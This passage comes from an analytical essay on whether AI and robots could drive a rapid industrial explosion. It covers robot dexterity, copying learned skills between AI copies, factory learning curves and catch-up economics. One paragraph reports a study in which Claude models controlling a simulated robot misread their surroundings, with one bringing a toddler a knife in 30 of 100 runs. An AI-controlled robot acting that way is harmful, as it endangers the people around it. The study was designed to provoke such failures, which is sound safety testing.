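The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubts that today's humanoid robots will learn human dexterity, because dexterity depends on a sense of touch that their makers hardly try to reproduce. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* reports that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while one robot hand from the Chinese company Unitree has 94 sensors. It also reports that an average man can lift at least 20 kilograms with each hand, while the Shadow hand, which its maker has called the most advanced five-fingered hand in the world, can carry only four.

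Better robot hands need new materials, sensors and motors, and Inference Magazine argues that AI cannot develop these by thought alone. Simulations predict only imperfectly how an artificial skin will stand up to a month of hard use. AI might suggest much better designs and so reduce the number of prototypes, but somebody still has to build each one and test it until it wears out.

A good reply to the argument about touch is that some skilled manual work can be done with little or no feeling. Benjie Holson, a roboticist, set humanoid robots a series of tasks that he expected to need more than cameras and simple grippers, and robots from the company Physical Intelligence soon did several of them without force sensing. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, he admits that he "wildly underestimated" what such robots could do. People with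 split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and almost no feeling, farm and weld. A factory can also avoid many uses of the hand by mounting a tool on an industrial arm, which may be far stronger than a person.

Brooks's argument probably applies best to repairs inside cramped equipment, where the worker has to find a connector by touch. Such jobs are a small part of the total, but a plant stops if nobody can do them. Until robots can, an AI in an industrial region can call a fitter. An AI working far from other industry may have to train a fitter first, or design the plant so that a robot can swap whole modules and send the broken ones away.

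For the capability school, the larger problem is that knowing what to do is different from being able to do it. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in five Claude models. The models nearly always responded safely to text descriptions of six everyday situations. When they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often misread their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The experiments were meant to provoke failures, so the rates are not typical, but the models still could not reliably apply their knowledge when controlling a robot.

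### Copying what one plant learns

Those who expect fast growth reply to the capability school that remote work already requires tacit knowledge, because a remote engineer has to learn a great deal about colleagues, customers and products that nobody has written down. An AI that could do nearly all remote work would therefore have found a way to acquire such knowledge. Once one copy had acquired it, the developer could give it to every other copy.

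People find it hard to pass on knowledge that they can't easily put into words. The Soviet instructors who taught the steelworkers at Baotou had to go home before they could teach those at Tangshan. An AI's skills can be just as hard to describe, since they consist of numbers in a network, but anyone who has the file can copy them exactly. Much of the capability school's theory depends on tacit knowledge spreading slowly, which need not be true of an AI's skills.

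A developer can pass on what an AI has learned by training the network on records from many robots and distributing the new version. Google DeepMind (2025) stated that an earlier Gemini Robotics model could learn across different robot bodies, and the current one works with both five-fingered hands and two-fingered grippers. The AI can also write notes and programs for its successors, which is quicker but passes on only what it manages to write down.

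The humanoid test by Artificial Analysis was a small trial of the second way. Each model had five practice episodes per task and then wrote notes, choosing what to include. Every scored episode was a fresh run that began with a copy of those notes, in a new room with a different layout. But every run used the same type of robot in the same simulator, so the test does not show whether the notes would help a different type of robot.

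In the joint research team's experiments, a model used recorded demonstrations to prepare a package of instructions, reference movements and programs. The package raised success on four simulated humanoid tasks from 70.8 to 90.8 per cent, but it helped less as the tasks differed more from the demonstrations. On one pair of real robot hands, the model succeeded in all three grasps when it had grasping routines written by a person, and failed all three without them. The team had not yet tested packages that robots shared with one another.

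Copying helps only with what plants have in common. Suppose a new steelworks has to learn 300 lessons, of which 200 apply to any steelworks and 100 depend on its own ore, furnace and power supply. Ten steelworks learning separately would need 3,000 lessons in total. If they shared everything they could, they would need 1,200, and each one after the first would have a third as much to learn. These proportions are invented. Nobody has measured them for an AI, though Lall would have expected the local part to be large.

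An AI would also copy its mistakes. Ishikawa chose water power for the Japanese mills he advised, and the harm was limited to ten mills because other engineers had chosen steam. If one model had planned all the mills, it might have chosen water power everywhere, leaving no steam-powered mills for comparison.

### How much plant learning slows an industrial explosion

The calculations of robot doubling times treat a new factory as if it worked as well as an old one. Let $b$ be the rate at which fully competent factories can build more factories, chosen so that their number would double every year. Suppose instead that each new factory starts at a share $s$ of full output and closes the remaining gap at a rate $k$ a year. Once growth is steady, its rate $r$ satisfies

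$$r^2 + (k - sb)\,r - bk = 0$$

and capacity doubles every $(\ln 2)/r$ years. The table gives the results. They ignore construction time and wear, which would make every figure longer.

| Time for a new factory to close half its gap | Doubling time if it starts at 50% of full output | Doubling time if it starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 5 years | 1.6 years | 2.5 years |
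| 20 years | 1.8 years | 4.0 years |

The need to learn each plant would therefore not prevent an industrial explosion by itself, but it could make growth much slower in the first decade. Over ten years, capacity grows about a thousandfold if it doubles every year, but 16-fold if it doubles every two and a half years. Copying would move later factories towards the left-hand column, because they would start with the lessons of earlier ones.

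The calculation also assumes that a factory can get everything it needs to build the next one. The German works in the earlier example can buy what it lacks. The other country would have to import machines until it had built up a wide range of industries, and its growth would depend on what it could export to pay for those machines.

### Capital and command

AI could supply the technical knowledge that Gerschenkron assumed banks and ministries would have. An official can use a current model to get a detailed account of spinning or steelmaking in an afternoon, check a contractor's estimate, or compare a plant's results with those of similar plants abroad.

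Someone with authority still has to act on the information. An AI adviser cannot raise taxes, grant land or guarantee a home market, as the Korean government did for its mobile phone makers. It also cannot make a minister cut off a failing firm that has powerful friends, which is the kind of discipline Amsden saw in Korea. The Japanese government of the 1880s had authority and money but poor advice. Many developing countries after 1945 had authority, money and good advice to some extent, and their industries stagnated anyway.

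Davidson and MacAskill discuss why authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion, so that a country could lose the race to general AI and still become the dominant industrial power. The idea resembles Gerschenkron's view that institutions became more coercive in more backward countries. A government that can clear land and direct investment without much opposition could probably build factories faster. But it may also fear that new industry will weaken its power, as Acemoglu and Robinson argued the rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary did. AI may reduce that fear, because a ruler who no longer needs a large industrial workforce has less reason to worry about strikes, or increase it, because the ruler has to trust whoever controls the machines.

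AI could also raise what Gerschenkron called tension. If a country could make ten times as much with available methods, its people would lose more by leaving obstacles in place. His theory doesn't help much in predicting whether that leads to reform or to more determined resistance, which is a political question.

If AI makes a plant more likely to succeed, raising capital for it should be easier, because lenders will accept a lower return when they expect fewer failures. But a country with little industry competes with Germany for the same money and machines. If an AI-run plant earns more in Germany, where suppliers are close, investors may build there first.

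### Why faster learning may not speed catch-up in proportion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who regard AI as a normal technology, expect its economic effects to take decades because people and organisations change slowly even when a technology improves fast. They compare AI with electricity, which did little for factories until owners redesigned their buildings and working methods around electric motors. Veblen's argument about newcomers suggests that new plants are an exception, because they have no old layout to change. But a new plant still needs permits, insurance, a grid connection and customers who trust its products.

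These delays affect $c$, the coefficient in the catch-up equations that sets how fast a country closes its gap. Nelson and Phelps linked $c$ to education, but when economists estimate it from productivity figures, it also picks up investment, credit and politics. In the Nelson–Phelps equation, $1/c$ is the average number of years an economy takes to adopt an available method. If adoption requires people to learn the method, then pay for and install the equipment, then get permission and reorganise the work, a rough version is

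$$c = \frac{1}{t_{\text{learn}} + t_{\text{invest}} + t_{\text{organise}}}$$

With $c$ at 0.03, the total is about 33 years. Suppose learning takes a third of that time and AI makes it ten times faster. The total falls to about 23 years, and $c$ rises to 0.043. Under the logistic equation, the follower that needed 142 years to get from a tenth to half of the leader's productivity would need about 77. If $c$ had risen tenfold, the follower would have needed only eight. Even instant learning would raise $c$ only to 0.045.

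The main uncertainty is the share that learning takes. If it were two thirds, the same AI would raise $c$ to 0.075 and cut the wait to about 36 years. Imam and Temple found that countries escaped the lowest group for capital much sooner than the lowest group for productivity, which suggests that buying equipment is seldom the longest delay. But productivity also depends on how well firms and governments are organised, so the comparison does not show that learning is the longest delay.

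The three stages can overlap, and AI could shorten all of them by designing cheaper plants, supervising construction or preparing permit applications. Robots that build factories would reduce the investment time directly, so Davidson and Hadshar's second stage matters more for $c$ than their first. Until such robots exist in large numbers, AI will probably speed up catch-up most for firms that already have money, suppliers and a grid connection, because their remaining work is mostly learning.
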